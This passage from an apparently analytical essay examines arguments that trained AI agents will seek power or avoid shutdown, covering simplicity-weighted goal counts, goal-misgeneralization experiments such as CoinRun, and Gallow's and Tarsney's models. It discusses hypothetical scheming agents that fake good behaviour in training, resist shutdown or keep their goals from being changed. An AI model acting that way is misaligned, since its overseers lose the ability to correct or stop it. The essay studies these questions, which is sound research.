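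One of the essay's authors replied that weighting programs by length is no longer indifference, because it assumes that some solutions are likelier than others. Hubinger answered that the weighting follows from indifference about individual bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both points are correct. The choice to be indifferent about bits rather than functions determines the result, as the choice of outcomes did in Pac-Man.

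Turner (2024) argued in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that to repair the argument for neural networks, we would have to estimate how much of the space of parameter settings leads to scheming. This is much harder than counting functions, because we would need to know how many settings produce each kind of behaviour. For example, exchanging two neurons along with all their connections changes the parameters but not what the network does. Turner thought that anyone who could make this estimate could probably make fundamental contributions to the theory of why networks generalize.

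Hubinger conceded that nobody understands parameter space well enough to do this, and that he had no airtight proof that deception is likely in neural networks. He still thought the basic style of reasoning was sound. Turner considered counts over abstract programs even less relevant than counts over functions, because they are not about neural networks at all. Turner is right that the dispute produced no usable number. But an unknown volume could be large or small, and he said he was not arguing that alignment is easy.

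### What good generalization leaves open

Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. The evidence about overfitting can't support such a low figure. It shows that networks tend to continue patterns in their training data, but if two goals lead to the same action in every training situation, both fit the pattern. An agent pursuing either goal could perform very well on new examples of its task.

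Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, make this point with two imaginary systems. One does what its designers intended, while the other has a different goal but behaves well because it knows people might otherwise shut it down. Both behave identically in training, so we can't tell which we will get, even with perfect feedback. Shah and colleagues expect inductive bias to make one much more likely than the other, though they don't say which. Krakovna co-wrote the paper, so the uniform draw in her later theorem is best read as a simplification.

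Belrose and Pope also argue that deep learning must favour the kind of generalization people want, since otherwise it would not be economically useful. A commenter replied that developers help produce this generalization. When a network generalizes badly, they work out what was missing from the training data, add it and retrain. The success of the systems people use therefore partly reflects these corrections. But developers can correct only the failures they notice, and a system's first real chance to resist shutdown may not come up in testing.

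### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers can find out which goal training selects by training an agent in situations where several goals lead to the same behavior, then testing it where they lead to different behavior. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with small agents that learned to play video games. In CoinRun, an agent starts on the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, which is the only way to earn points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

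Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It still got some coins, partly because they lay in its path, so the researchers calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. The trained agents missed it somewhat less often than that, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

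The outcome was much better when just 2 percent of the training levels (about 2,000 of the standard 100,000) had randomly placed coins, and adding more of these levels helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and also found that more varied training prevented the failure.

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that counting possible goals gives no reason to expect the agents to learn to get the coin, since an astronomical number of strange rules would fit the random levels in training and then fail on new ones. The agents learned to get the coin anyway, presumably because that rule was much simpler than the others.

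The original failure is also hard to reconcile with a random draw. If the agent had assigned random values to every state it had not seen, it should have headed for arbitrary places once the coin moved, but it went right. Langosco and colleagues also repeated training with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and other chance events, and found consistent behaviour in each experiment. A random draw from a large set of goals would have produced a different goal almost every time.

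### Which goals did agents learn?

The table shows what happened in CoinRun and six other cases. The first four come from Langosco and colleagues and the rest from Shah and colleagues.

| Intended task | What the system did in a new situation | Why that had worked before |
|---|---|---|
| Get a coin | Ran to the end of the level | The coin was always there |
| Find cheese in a maze | Went to the top right corner | The cheese was always there |
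| Reach a yellow line | Usually chose a yellow gem over a red line | The target was always yellow |
| Open chests using keys | Collected keys it did not need | Keys were scarce |
| Chop trees sustainably | Chopped until no trees were left | It had been too slow to run out |
| Visit spheres in the right order | Followed a guide that went the wrong way | The guide had always been right |
| Work out sums, asking for any unknown values | Asked for a value when none was missing | Every example had two unknowns |

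In each case the system pursued something easy to name that had coincided with success. In the third, the agent had to choose between a gem of the right colour and a line of the right shape. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. Both choices fit the training data, so choosing between them at random would have given about 50 percent.

Of these agents, the keys-and-chests agent comes closest to seeking power, because it gathered more of a resource than it could use. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and the agent earned points only for opening chests. Each key opened one chest, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of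 keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues give no failure rate for this test, but the agent scored much lower than in training.

The power-seeking theorems would explain an agent's pursuit of resources by the many goals that resources serve. The simpler explanation for this agent's behaviour is that it came to collect keys for their own sake because they had been useful for one particular goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn to pursue than chests because they gave the agent more frequent signs of progress.

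This case also shows that a learned goal need not fit the training data exactly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a version of the game in which the unintended goal rewards both keys and chests. In levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent with this goal collects keys slightly too early but still opens chests. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours for keys. Krakovna and Kramár's set contains only goals for which the agent's training behaviour was optimal, and they assume that this behaviour was also optimal for the training reward. Together, these conditions would exclude any goal that led to even slightly early key collection. Similarly, the cheese-seeking agent still relied on the top right corner when the cheese could appear anywhere in an area near that corner during training, unless the area was quite large.

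### Trees, shields and a misleading guide

In the tree-harvesting experiment, the agent never stopped learning and nobody reset its environment. It earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. At first it acted at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees. Every improvement in its chopping brought more reward, and its experience gave it no way to distinguish chopping sustainably from chopping as fast as possible.

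The agent then became good enough to destroy the forest in most of the 256 copies of the environment, and for a long time it got almost no reward. The forest recovered once the agent learned to stop chopping when three or fewer trees remained, and the agent later learned to wait until there were at least seven. When Shah and colleagues changed the rules so that trees could not grow back once they had all gone, the agent still wiped them out, this time permanently. The agent created the new situation itself by becoming more capable, without anyone moving it to a different environment.

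Some learned goals fall between the intended one and the simplest alternative. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and it could also pick up shields. An agent trained on games of 25 steps almost always had monsters nearby. When it then played games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and kept collecting shields, which were now useless. But as the game went on, it collected fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have. Training on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, solved the problem.

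Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how often such failures happen in practice. However, they found one failure without setting out to produce it. During training, a guide visited coloured spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a guide that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving, and scored far worse than an agent acting at random.

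The last row of the table involves Gopher, a language model that Shah and colleagues gave ten worked examples but did not train further. Each example had two unknown values, and the model had to ask the user for both. It coped well with one or three unknowns, but when asked to add 6 and 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?" Shah and colleagues also considered InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative even when this was harmful. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first, so the training feedback itself may have favoured such advice.

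### Did the CoinRun agent have a goal?

The uniform draw assumes that a trained agent has a single goal. Belrose and Pope doubt this too, arguing that a trained system has many habits triggered by different situations, and that a "goal" is often just a convenient summary of them.

The CoinRun agent gives them some support. Its actor chose moves, and its critic estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's apparent goal, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

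Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agent's actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. "Go right" still predicts the agent's behaviour better than a random reward function would. But someone who inspected the agent and found only what the critic valued would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

### When varied training would not help

Anyone trying to predict a trained objective can therefore start with a short list of candidates. Langosco and colleagues expect unintended goals to correlate with reward in training and to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they depend on simpler features or because they give more frequent feedback. For shutdown, the question would be whether continuing to run or stopping when asked correlated with reward in training. None of these experiments tested this, because none gave the agent an off switch it could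 avoid.

The 2 percent result suggests that a little of the right experience can change which goal an agent learns, but it is hard to know what experience to add. The CoinRun researchers knew that the coin's position was the problem because they had created the problem themselves. Shah and colleagues point out that countless features of the world stay fixed during any training run, such as the absence of a major war, and that a learned goal could depend on any of them.

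Varied training would do even less against a scheming agent. As another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued, an agent that understands it is in training can earn full reward whatever it values, so almost any goal fits the data. A scheming CoinRun agent would collect every randomly placed coin until training ended. The agents in these experiments were far too simple to scheme, so we can infer little from their failures about which goals would survive in a system that could.

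## What happens when simpler goals count for more?

If simpler goals count for more, the theorems no longer guarantee that most of the probability goes to goals that favour staying on. Rearranging a goal usually makes its description longer, and the more rearrangements there are, the more bits it takes to specify one. Each rearranged goal therefore gets less weight, which roughly cancels the effect of there being more of them. The result then depends on which goals are short in the language used to describe them, though the tendency isn't reversed.

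### Measuring the length of a goal

The description length of a goal, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that computes its rewards. Suppose an environment has 1,000 numbered states, and each gets a reward of 0 or 1. A program that rewards every even-numbered state might take 50 bits. A goal with no pattern takes about 1,000 bits, because the program has to list the rewards one by one. The plain count gives both goals the same weight. Simplicity weighting gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L, so the goal that rewards even-numbered states gets about 2^950 times as much weight as the one with no pattern.

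We can think of this weighting as writing programs by tossing a coin for each bit. A goal's weight is the chance that the tosses produce a program that computes it. Because no complete program may be the beginning of a longer one, the weights add up to at most 1, by the Kraft inequality.

If we swap the rewards of states 7 and 412 in the goal that rewards even-numbered states, the program must include the exception. Specifying two states out of 1,000 takes about 20 bits, which divides the goal's weight by about a million. But the same swap barely changes the weight of a goal that rewards only state 7, because a program that rewards only state 412 is about as long.

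### Turner's attempt at a proof

In 2021, Turner tried to show that giving simpler goals more weight does not protect against power-seeking. He compared choosing a goal to playing Minesweeper on a board where the mirror image of every safe square hides a mine. He argued that the simple ways of picking a square can't all be safe. If a program picks a safe square, adding an instruction to swap the row and column numbers produces a program that picks a mine and is only a few bits longer.

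He applied the same reasoning to the swap of states behind his theorems. A program could find this swap by trying every permutation until one met the theorem's conditions, so Turner argued that describing it would take a fairly small number of bits, C. It follows that

P(power-seeking goals) ≥ 2^−C × P(other goals).

This is a weak guarantee even if C is small. If C is 15 bits, the guarantee is only that power-seeking goals have at least 1/32,768 as much probability as the others. Turner expected the true figure to be much higher, since many other permutations would also work and some power-seeking goals have short descriptions.

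Turner had also mistakenly claimed that C was the same for every environment. To check whether a permutation meets the conditions, the program needs a description of the environment, and the length of that description counts towards C. Otherwise every string would count as simple, because a short program could copy it from the input. He corrected the post and acknowledged that the bound gets weaker as environments get more complex.

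### Shah's answer and his retraction

A reader raised the same problem in a forum discussion of Turner's webcam example. The reader asked whether the results would hold under a Kolmogorov prior, which weights goals by program length, or a minimal-circuit prior, which favours goals that small logic circuits can compute. Rohin Shah replied that the numbers would change but the conclusion would probably be similar. He said that for every goal that didn't favour survival, there would be N goals that did, each longer by at most a small constant.

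Another commenter objected that a constant number of bits can't distinguish between N permutations when N is large. Shah agreed and added a term that grows with log N. With that term, power-seeking might be slightly less probable than the alternative, though he didn't expect the bound to be tight. The commenter pointed out that the "constant" also had to cover a description of the environment, which would take well over 100 bits even in a very simple case. The lower bound guaranteed for power-seeking goals was therefore less than 2^−100 times the probability of the other goals. Shah retracted his original claim. He still thought similar results would hold in practice, but said the argument for them was weaker than he had thought and the effect was probably weaker too.

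Turner replied with a kind of goal that gives a reward of 1 for taking a particular action at a particular moment and 0 otherwise. Changing the action barely changes the length of the goal's description, so fairly simple goals can make any sequence of actions optimal. This supports his earlier conclusion that goals over actions produce no tendency to survive. It gives less support to the tendency to survive that he found for goals over outcomes, because shutdown may be easier to describe than other outcomes.

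### Why the numbers cancel

The calculations below are new. Under the weighted bound, the odds in favor of the larger set are at least nλ, where n is the number of permuted versions of each goal and λ is the lowest probability of any permuted version relative to the original goal.

Suppose that a program for a permuted goal consists of the original program, log₂ n bits that say which swap to make, and c bits for everything else, including any description of the environment. Then

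λ = 2^−(c + log₂ n) = 2^−c / n, and so nλ = 2^−c.

The number of permuted goals no longer appears. The table leaves out c, and including it would lower every figure in the last column by the same factor.

| Permuted versions (n) | Bits to name one | Relative weight of each (λ) | Odds from the plain count | Odds guaranteed by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1/4 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
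| 1,048,576 | 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Giving some swaps very short names can't restore the majority, because by the Kraft inequality the factors for all the swaps add up to at most 1. This limits how much Turner can strengthen his bound by adding up the contributions of many permutations, as he hopes to do. If we describe each new goal as an old goal plus a swap, all the permutations together guarantee at most even odds.

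The cancellation affects only the odds we can guarantee. The true odds could still be far above one to one, because a permuted goal may have a much shorter description than "take this goal and apply swap number 738", as happens with goals that reward a single state.

But they can't rise without limit. Take an agent that chooses among a finite list of final outcomes, one of which is shutdown. For any program that computes a goal, we can add an instruction at the front to give shutdown more reward than anything else. If the instruction takes d bits, the new program has 2^−d times the weight of the old one, and different programs remain different. Adding up over every program whose goal favours avoiding shutdown gives

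P(favours shutdown) ≥ 2^−d × P(favours avoiding shutdown).

The odds in favour of avoiding shutdown can't exceed 2^d to 1, where d depends on how many bits it takes to list the outcomes and pick out shutdown. If d is 10, the limit is 1,024 to 1, even if the agent has a trillion other outcomes to choose from. A very complicated environment could make the limit too high to matter, but the plain count has no such limit.

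### Short goals on both sides

The next table shows how much the results depend on names. It covers only goals that reward a single outcome, in a setting with 1,024 outcomes besides shutdown.

| Bits to name shutdown | Bits to name each other outcome | Odds of avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 21 | 1 to 1,024 |

"Be in the shutdown state" may be one of the simplest goals, because shutdown could well have a short description. In many models it is the only state the agent can never leave, so a program can identify it from that property alone.

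The goal "get more of feature x for ever" is also short. It doesn't specify a particular outcome, and it gives the agent a reason to stay on whenever getting more of x requires it to keep working. Many tasks that people want done have roughly this form. Shah suggested that an explicitly represented utility function would have to be fairly simple, and that simple ones seem especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. That is plausible, but goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to include avoiding shutdown, because an agent's goal could be to switch itself off.

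The simplest goal probably gives every state the same reward, so every action is optimal and swapping rewards between states changes nothing. Many other short goals give the same reward to most outcomes because they refer to so little. One commenter raised this about Turner's example of the robot and the vase. A goal that doesn't refer to the vase gives the robot no reason to spare it. Such goals are extremely rare if every state gets its own random reward, but they could have most of the weight once simpler goals count for more. The theorems' majorities compare only goals that strictly prefer one option, so they don't apply to an indifferent robot.

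Another reader used simplicity to argue that power-seeking goals are more likely than the goals people want. In the reader's made-up example, the simplest goal of any kind is 20 bits shorter than the simplest goal that captures human values, and turning it into a power-seeking goal adds 15 bits. The power-seeking goal is then 5 bits shorter than the one that captures human values, which gives it 32 times the weight. Turner liked the argument but noted that the simplest goal is probably the constant one, which no permutation can turn into a power-seeking goal. The reader suggested starting instead from the simplest goal that isn't indifferent.

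The repaired argument is a better reason for concern than the original count because it compares harmful goals with intended ones. But training also removes goals that don't fit the feedback, however short they are. The 32-to-1 advantage matters only if the shorter goal leads to the same behaviour as the intended one throughout training.

### Goals built from a few features

Rewards built from a few features can be rearranged in far fewer ways than rewards assigned to each state separately. The rewards of 1,000 states can be rearranged in about 4 × 10^2,567 ways, while the weights on four features can be rearranged in only 24.

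This helps the theorems in one respect. If the features have equally short names, a reward of 5 points per key and 1 per sword has the same description length as one with the numbers swapped. Then λ is 1, and simplicity weighting doesn't change the majority over features. But that majority is small. It was at least three to one in Turner and Tadepalli's key-and-sword example, far below the enormous ratios that come from counting states.

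Sometimes rearranging the weights in a reward function doesn't change what the agent chooses. In one of Turner's examples, an agent starts in the middle of a grid and can go left, ending at (−1, −1), or right, ending at (1, 1). Its reward is a times its horizontal coordinate plus b times its vertical coordinate, so the right end is worth a + b and the left end is worth −(a + b). The agent goes right if a + b is positive and left if it is negative. Swapping a and b changes neither value, so the agent makes the same choice.

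The signs of the weights matter in the same way in Turner's more realistic examples. He imagined training an agent to play the strategy game StarCraft II, with a reward equal to the weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any weight is positive, he expected a capable learner to gather that resource. If all the weights are negative, it should throw its resources away and have no reason to avoid losing. If they are all zero, it learns nothing. He made a similar prediction for a Minecraft agent that earns points for iron ore and coal stored near its starting point after two days of game time. One positive weight should be enough to make a good learner stay alive.

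These were thought experiments, and Turner admitted that people could have reached the same conclusions without the theorems. They do suggest that asking whether designers tend to reward agents for having things is more useful than asking how many rearrangements exist. Designers often do reward this, so rewards built from features give some support to the worry that agents will seek resources. But a designer could also include "complied with a shutdown request" as a feature and give it a large positive weight.

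### Evidence that networks favour simple functions

Simplicity weighting matters mainly if training favours simple solutions. Researchers have tested this by setting a network's parameters at random and recording which function it computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a small network with seven inputs and one output, all either 0 or 1. The inputs can take 128 combinations of values, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38.

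Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled up to 10 billion random sets of parameters for a neural network. Some functions came up repeatedly, which almost certainly would not have happened if every function had been equally likely. All the common functions were simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could greatly shorten the list of their outputs. By extrapolating from the sample, the researchers estimated that the most and least likely functions differ in probability by 39 orders of magnitude. They found a similar pattern in a larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs.

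Those networks were untrained. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether the bias remains after training. In each experiment they trained between 10,000 and a million networks until each got every training example right, then counted how often each pattern of answers to the test examples appeared. These frequencies closely matched estimates of how often random parameters that fit the training data would give the same answers. Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of the bias comes from the way parameters map to functions, and that the training method has a smaller effect.

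That effect isn't always small. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated how well a typical set of parameters that fits the training data would recognize new handwritten digits, and compared this with how well parameters found by ordinary gradient descent do.

| Training examples | Typical parameters that fit | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% correct | 58.7% correct |
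| 300 | 66.6% correct | 83.2% correct |
| 600 | 75.0% correct | 88.5% correct |

The gap narrowed with more data in most of their tests, but it was large when data were scarce. This matters for shutdown, since training may include few relevant examples. Hubinger proposed counting parameter settings instead of functions, and these results suggest that such a count could be a poor guide where we most need one. The networks had only about 76,000 parameters, each limited to two values, so the gap may differ in size in modern systems.

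The most informative experiment, in Mingard, Rees and colleagues' *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), varied the strength of a network's preference for simplicity. It again used seven inputs, but with a ten-layer network, and weakened the preference by drawing larger random parameters. The number of possible functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. With the stronger preference, each extra bit also roughly halved a function's probability. The two effects cancelled, so the network was about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. The number of permuted goals and their weight cancel in the same way.

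With the weaker bias, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that together they were more likely. Mingard and colleagues then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. On simple tasks, the version with the weaker bias made far more mistakes. So even a very strong preference for simple goals would not necessarily outweigh the larger number of complex ones. To tell whether it does, we would need to know how quickly a goal's probability falls with each extra bit of complexity.

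Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also favour simple functions. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews evidence that they do so more strongly than LSTMs, an older design. In one line of work it describes, transformers learned the shortest RASP program that fit the training data. RASP is a programming language that mirrors the operations a transformer can perform. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) describes how this preference can stop transformers learning the right function when their inputs contain random errors. The preference is not inevitable, since *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions networks that researchers designed to favour complex functions.

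These experiments measured the simplicity of the function from inputs to answers, which for an agent means its behaviour, rather than the simplicity of a goal. A goal can be much simpler than the behaviour it requires, as with "win at chess", and simple behaviour such as pressing the same button for ever may serve no goal at all. "Go right" in CoinRun was simple both as a goal and as behaviour, which may partly explain why training produced it.

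### Simple in which language?

A function with a short program isn't always simple for a neural network. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, takes one line in most programming languages. But changing any single bit of the input changes the answer, and functions this sensitive are hard for transformers to learn.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers with random parameters are biased against sensitive functions. When inputs are long enough, some inputs always give the same output whichever single bit is changed. This implies that transformers should be practically unable to learn FIRST, a function that depends only on the first bit of its input. FIRST is about as short as a program can be, so program length was a poor guide to what random transformers compute. Random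 transformers were also a poor guide to what trained ones can learn, since in experiments trained transformers learned FIRST for inputs of practical length.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) connects training to simplicity more closely, though only in theory. It studies an idealized transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly. If the shortest program for a function has K bits, the smallest weights that can compute it have a total size proportional to K / log K when K is large. Developers commonly penalize large weights during training, so there is some reason to expect training to favor functions with short programs. But the result covers only the best possible solution, which training may not find. Musat's preliminary work also suggests that drawing weights at random from the usual distributions would not reproduce simplicity weighting.

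Program length depends on the programming language. Translating from one language to another adds a fixed number of bits, which is negligible when we compare very long programs but can greatly change probabilities, since 100 extra bits divide a goal's weight by about 10^30. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that any actual predictor, including a neural network, must use a particular, computable measure of description length. If so, we can't determine which goals are simple without looking at the system that learns them.

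Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring a goal's length given all the information that is already available. This seems right for a network that has learned from human writing. The goal "stop when the person in charge asks" would be extremely long in a bare programming language, because the program would have to define a person, authority and a request. A network that already represents these concepts only needs to refer to them. If it had a thousand concepts, picking one would take about ten bits.

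The concepts a network already has weaken the argument that power-seeking goals are simpler than the ones people want. The 20-bit gap in that argument depends on the assumption that human values take many bits to describe. For a network that has already learned about human values from text, the gap could be much smaller, and it might even favour the intended goal. Existing concepts don't automatically favour safe goals, though, because they would also shorten the description of "gain control over other people".

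## Do other models of an agent's goals give the same result?

Other models of an agent's goals only partly give the same result. Two philosophers have rebuilt the argument without assuming that an agent collects rewards from states. J. Dmitri Gallow found in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that an agent with random desires favours some kinds of choice, but not most of the ones people worry about. Christian Tarsney proved in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that some gains in power appeal to every agent that isn't completely indifferent, wherever its goal came from. Tarsney's result doesn't depend on how training weights goals, but few real choices meet its conditions.

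### How Gallow draws an agent's desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to every "world", meaning a complete history from the beginning to the end of time. A world includes Sia's own choices, so two different acts never lead to the same world. Gallow wanted to allow for an agent that is calculating the digits of π and would prefer not to stop to disempower humanity.

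He grants for the sake of argument that we know nothing about Sia's desires, and he puts three constraints on the random draw:

1. Every world has the same expected value.
2. A world's value is as likely to be above that expectation by a given amount as below it by the same amount.
3. Learning how much Sia values some worlds tells us nothing about how much it values others.

Some of his results also require the values to come from a single normal distribution (a bell curve). Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the worlds the act might lead to, weighted by their probabilities.

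In a one-off decision, any two acts are then equally likely to be the better one. This is because the difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent, symmetric quantities, so it is equally likely to be positive or negative. The second constraint matters here because it excludes skewed distributions like the one used in Turner's crossroads counterexample.

### Why a predictable act has an edge

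With three or more acts, one can be the best more often than the others even if, in every pair, each act is equally likely to be the better one. Gallow gives an example in which the three acts' chances of being best are 38, 33 and 29 percent. The new calculation in the table gives the same figures for acts that lead to one, two or four equally likely worlds.

| Worlds the act might lead to | Standard deviation of its expected utility | Chance that it is best |
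|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 29% |

Averaging over several worlds makes an act's expected utility less extreme. The most predictable act is therefore the most likely to be both the best and the worst, in the sense that it has the highest chance of each. Gallow proves that, if values are normally distributed, an act's chance of being best always rises as its outcome becomes more predictable.

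He also proves that when there are n acts, each has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being best, which is 25 percent for three acts. In a one-off decision, no act can have more than a 50 percent chance of being best, because the best act must beat every rival and an act has only a 50 percent chance of beating any particular one.

### Keeping choices open and keeping desires

Decisions made in stages can produce much larger biases. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, ending the game, or wait. Suppose there are five prizes and Sia's values for them are independent draws from the same distribution. Sia takes the first prize only if it likes that one best, so it waits 80 percent of the time. With a hundred prizes, it waits 99 percent of the time. The orbit theorems give the same n/(n + 1) figures.

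Gallow considers two kinds of agent that plan ahead, and finds that both tend to wait. A resolute agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, while a sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose later and picks its first step accordingly.

An agent can want more choices without wanting to survive. Suppose Sia can stop safely or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying, and faces the same choice each time it survives. If the game ends after ten rounds, Sia has eleven possible plans, and only one involves never playing. Gallow considers a resolute Sia that is equally likely to choose any plan. By a new calculation, this Sia plays at least once 91 percent of the time and dies 53 percent of the time.

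Gallow does find a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can keep its desires and later choose between a and b, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose a. If it keeps them, it gets whichever of two worlds it now prefers. If it changes them, it gets a third world, in which its desires are different and it chooses a. If the values it now assigns to the three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

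Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. Their argument doesn't affect Gallow's calculation, because Sia compares the two options while it still has its old desires.

### Would random desires favour shutdown?

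Staying on gives Sia more plans to choose from, but those plans may leave more to chance. In the discussion of his draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow said he had no idea whether the bias towards more choices or the bias against chance would be stronger in a complicated case that a reader had proposed. The next table shows new calculations for a simpler case, in which shutdown leads to one certain world, every plan for staying on leads to different worlds, and all values are independent and normally distributed.

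| Plans for staying on | Sia shuts down if each plan has one certain result | Sia shuts down if each plan has 100 equally likely results |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 31% |

The first column matches the orbit count. In the second, each plan's value is an average of a hundred unrelated values and is therefore close to the middle, so shutdown often ranks highest just by being somewhat better than average. Real shutdown wouldn't make the rest of history certain, but Gallow points out that protecting a highly disruptive agent's life might leave more to chance than ending that life.

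The second column depends heavily on his third constraint. If Sia valued all hundred results of a plan equally, averaging would change nothing and the first column would apply. One reader of the draft expected real agents to violate the constraint "very strongly", because they would value similar worlds similarly.

The same assumption affects Gallow's finding that random desires don't favour better technology. Another reader imagined an agent with a million steps in which to make small changes to the world. The agent could use the first step to improve its technology and then make larger changes. The reader argued that most of the best plans might start this way even if the agent were equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. Gallow's result only compares plans in pairs, so it doesn't rule this out.

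Suppose Sia can reach ten worlds with the technology and ten without it. If all twenty values are independent, the technology is better half the time. But if the ten worlds without it are so similar that Sia values them equally, the technology is better ten times in eleven. Technology is attractive because it lets an agent reach outcomes that differ in ways it cares about, and Gallow's model treats even tiny differences as important. He replied that he had chosen the most natural neutral distribution he could think of, and asked critics what they would use instead.

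### Why Gallow doesn't predict disempowerment

Gallow considers whether any of the three biases would lead Sia to eliminate people. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to remove them would depend on how they responded. Sia might have more choices if nobody could threaten it, or fewer, since other agents often create decisions it would not otherwise face. An agent that wants to keep its desires has a reason to stop people from changing them, but people could also help it get what it wants.

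Gallow also distinguishes between an act being more likely than its alternatives and being likely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. This is a good reply to the claim he is targeting, that catastrophe is the "default outcome", but it is less reassuring to anyone who thinks a small chance of catastrophe is too much. Tarsney notes that even a 50 percent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

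Gallow's work also doesn't show that real AI systems are safe. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024, *Artificial Intelligence*) point out that his negative results depend on the assumption of random desires just as much as the arguments he criticizes do. Gallow himself says that an agent trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to have any other particular desire.

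### How Tarsney measures power

Tarsney models an agent that makes a series of choices, with chance events along the way, and ends at one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy the agent could choose gives a probability distribution over outcomes, called a lottery. The agent has more power when it has a larger set of lotteries to choose from. Unlike POWER, which averages over goals, this set doesn't depend on what the agent wants.

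His random agent has a utility for each outcome. He assumes that every way of permuting these utilities is equally likely, that no range of utilities is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. He doesn't assume that the utilities are independent. The table lists four ways one situation can offer more power than another, and how a random agent chooses between the two situations in each case.

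| How the larger set of lotteries compares with the smaller | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Contains all of it, and more | Is more likely to choose the larger set |
| Extends beyond it in every direction | Almost certainly chooses the larger set |
| Contains a permuted copy of it, and more | Is at least as likely to choose the larger set |
| Extends beyond a permuted copy in every direction | Is more likely to choose the larger set |

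As an example of the second kind, suppose there are three outcomes. In a weak position, an agent can give any one of them a 50 percent chance and each of the others 25 percent. In a strong position, it can give any one an 80 percent chance and each of the others 10 percent. If its utilities for the outcomes are 1, 0.5 and 0, the highest expected utility it can get is 0.625 in the weak position and 0.85 in the strong one. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes prefers the strong position, because it makes the agent's favourite outcome more likely.

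This proof doesn't assume that goals are drawn at random, so it also applies to a goal that training produced. Gallow objected that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, its value is automatic and uninteresting, since costless birthday candles would be valuable in the same sense. Tarsney replies that agents would also take risks to get more power. In the example, the agent would accept up to a 26 percent risk of its worst outcome for a chance of moving from the weak position to the strong one.

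The third kind gives a weaker result because the extra lotteries may not lead any more agents to choose the option that offers them. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes. One has probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which is the "up" lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped. The extra one has probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2, and this would be true without the extra lottery.

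### Does survival always give more power?

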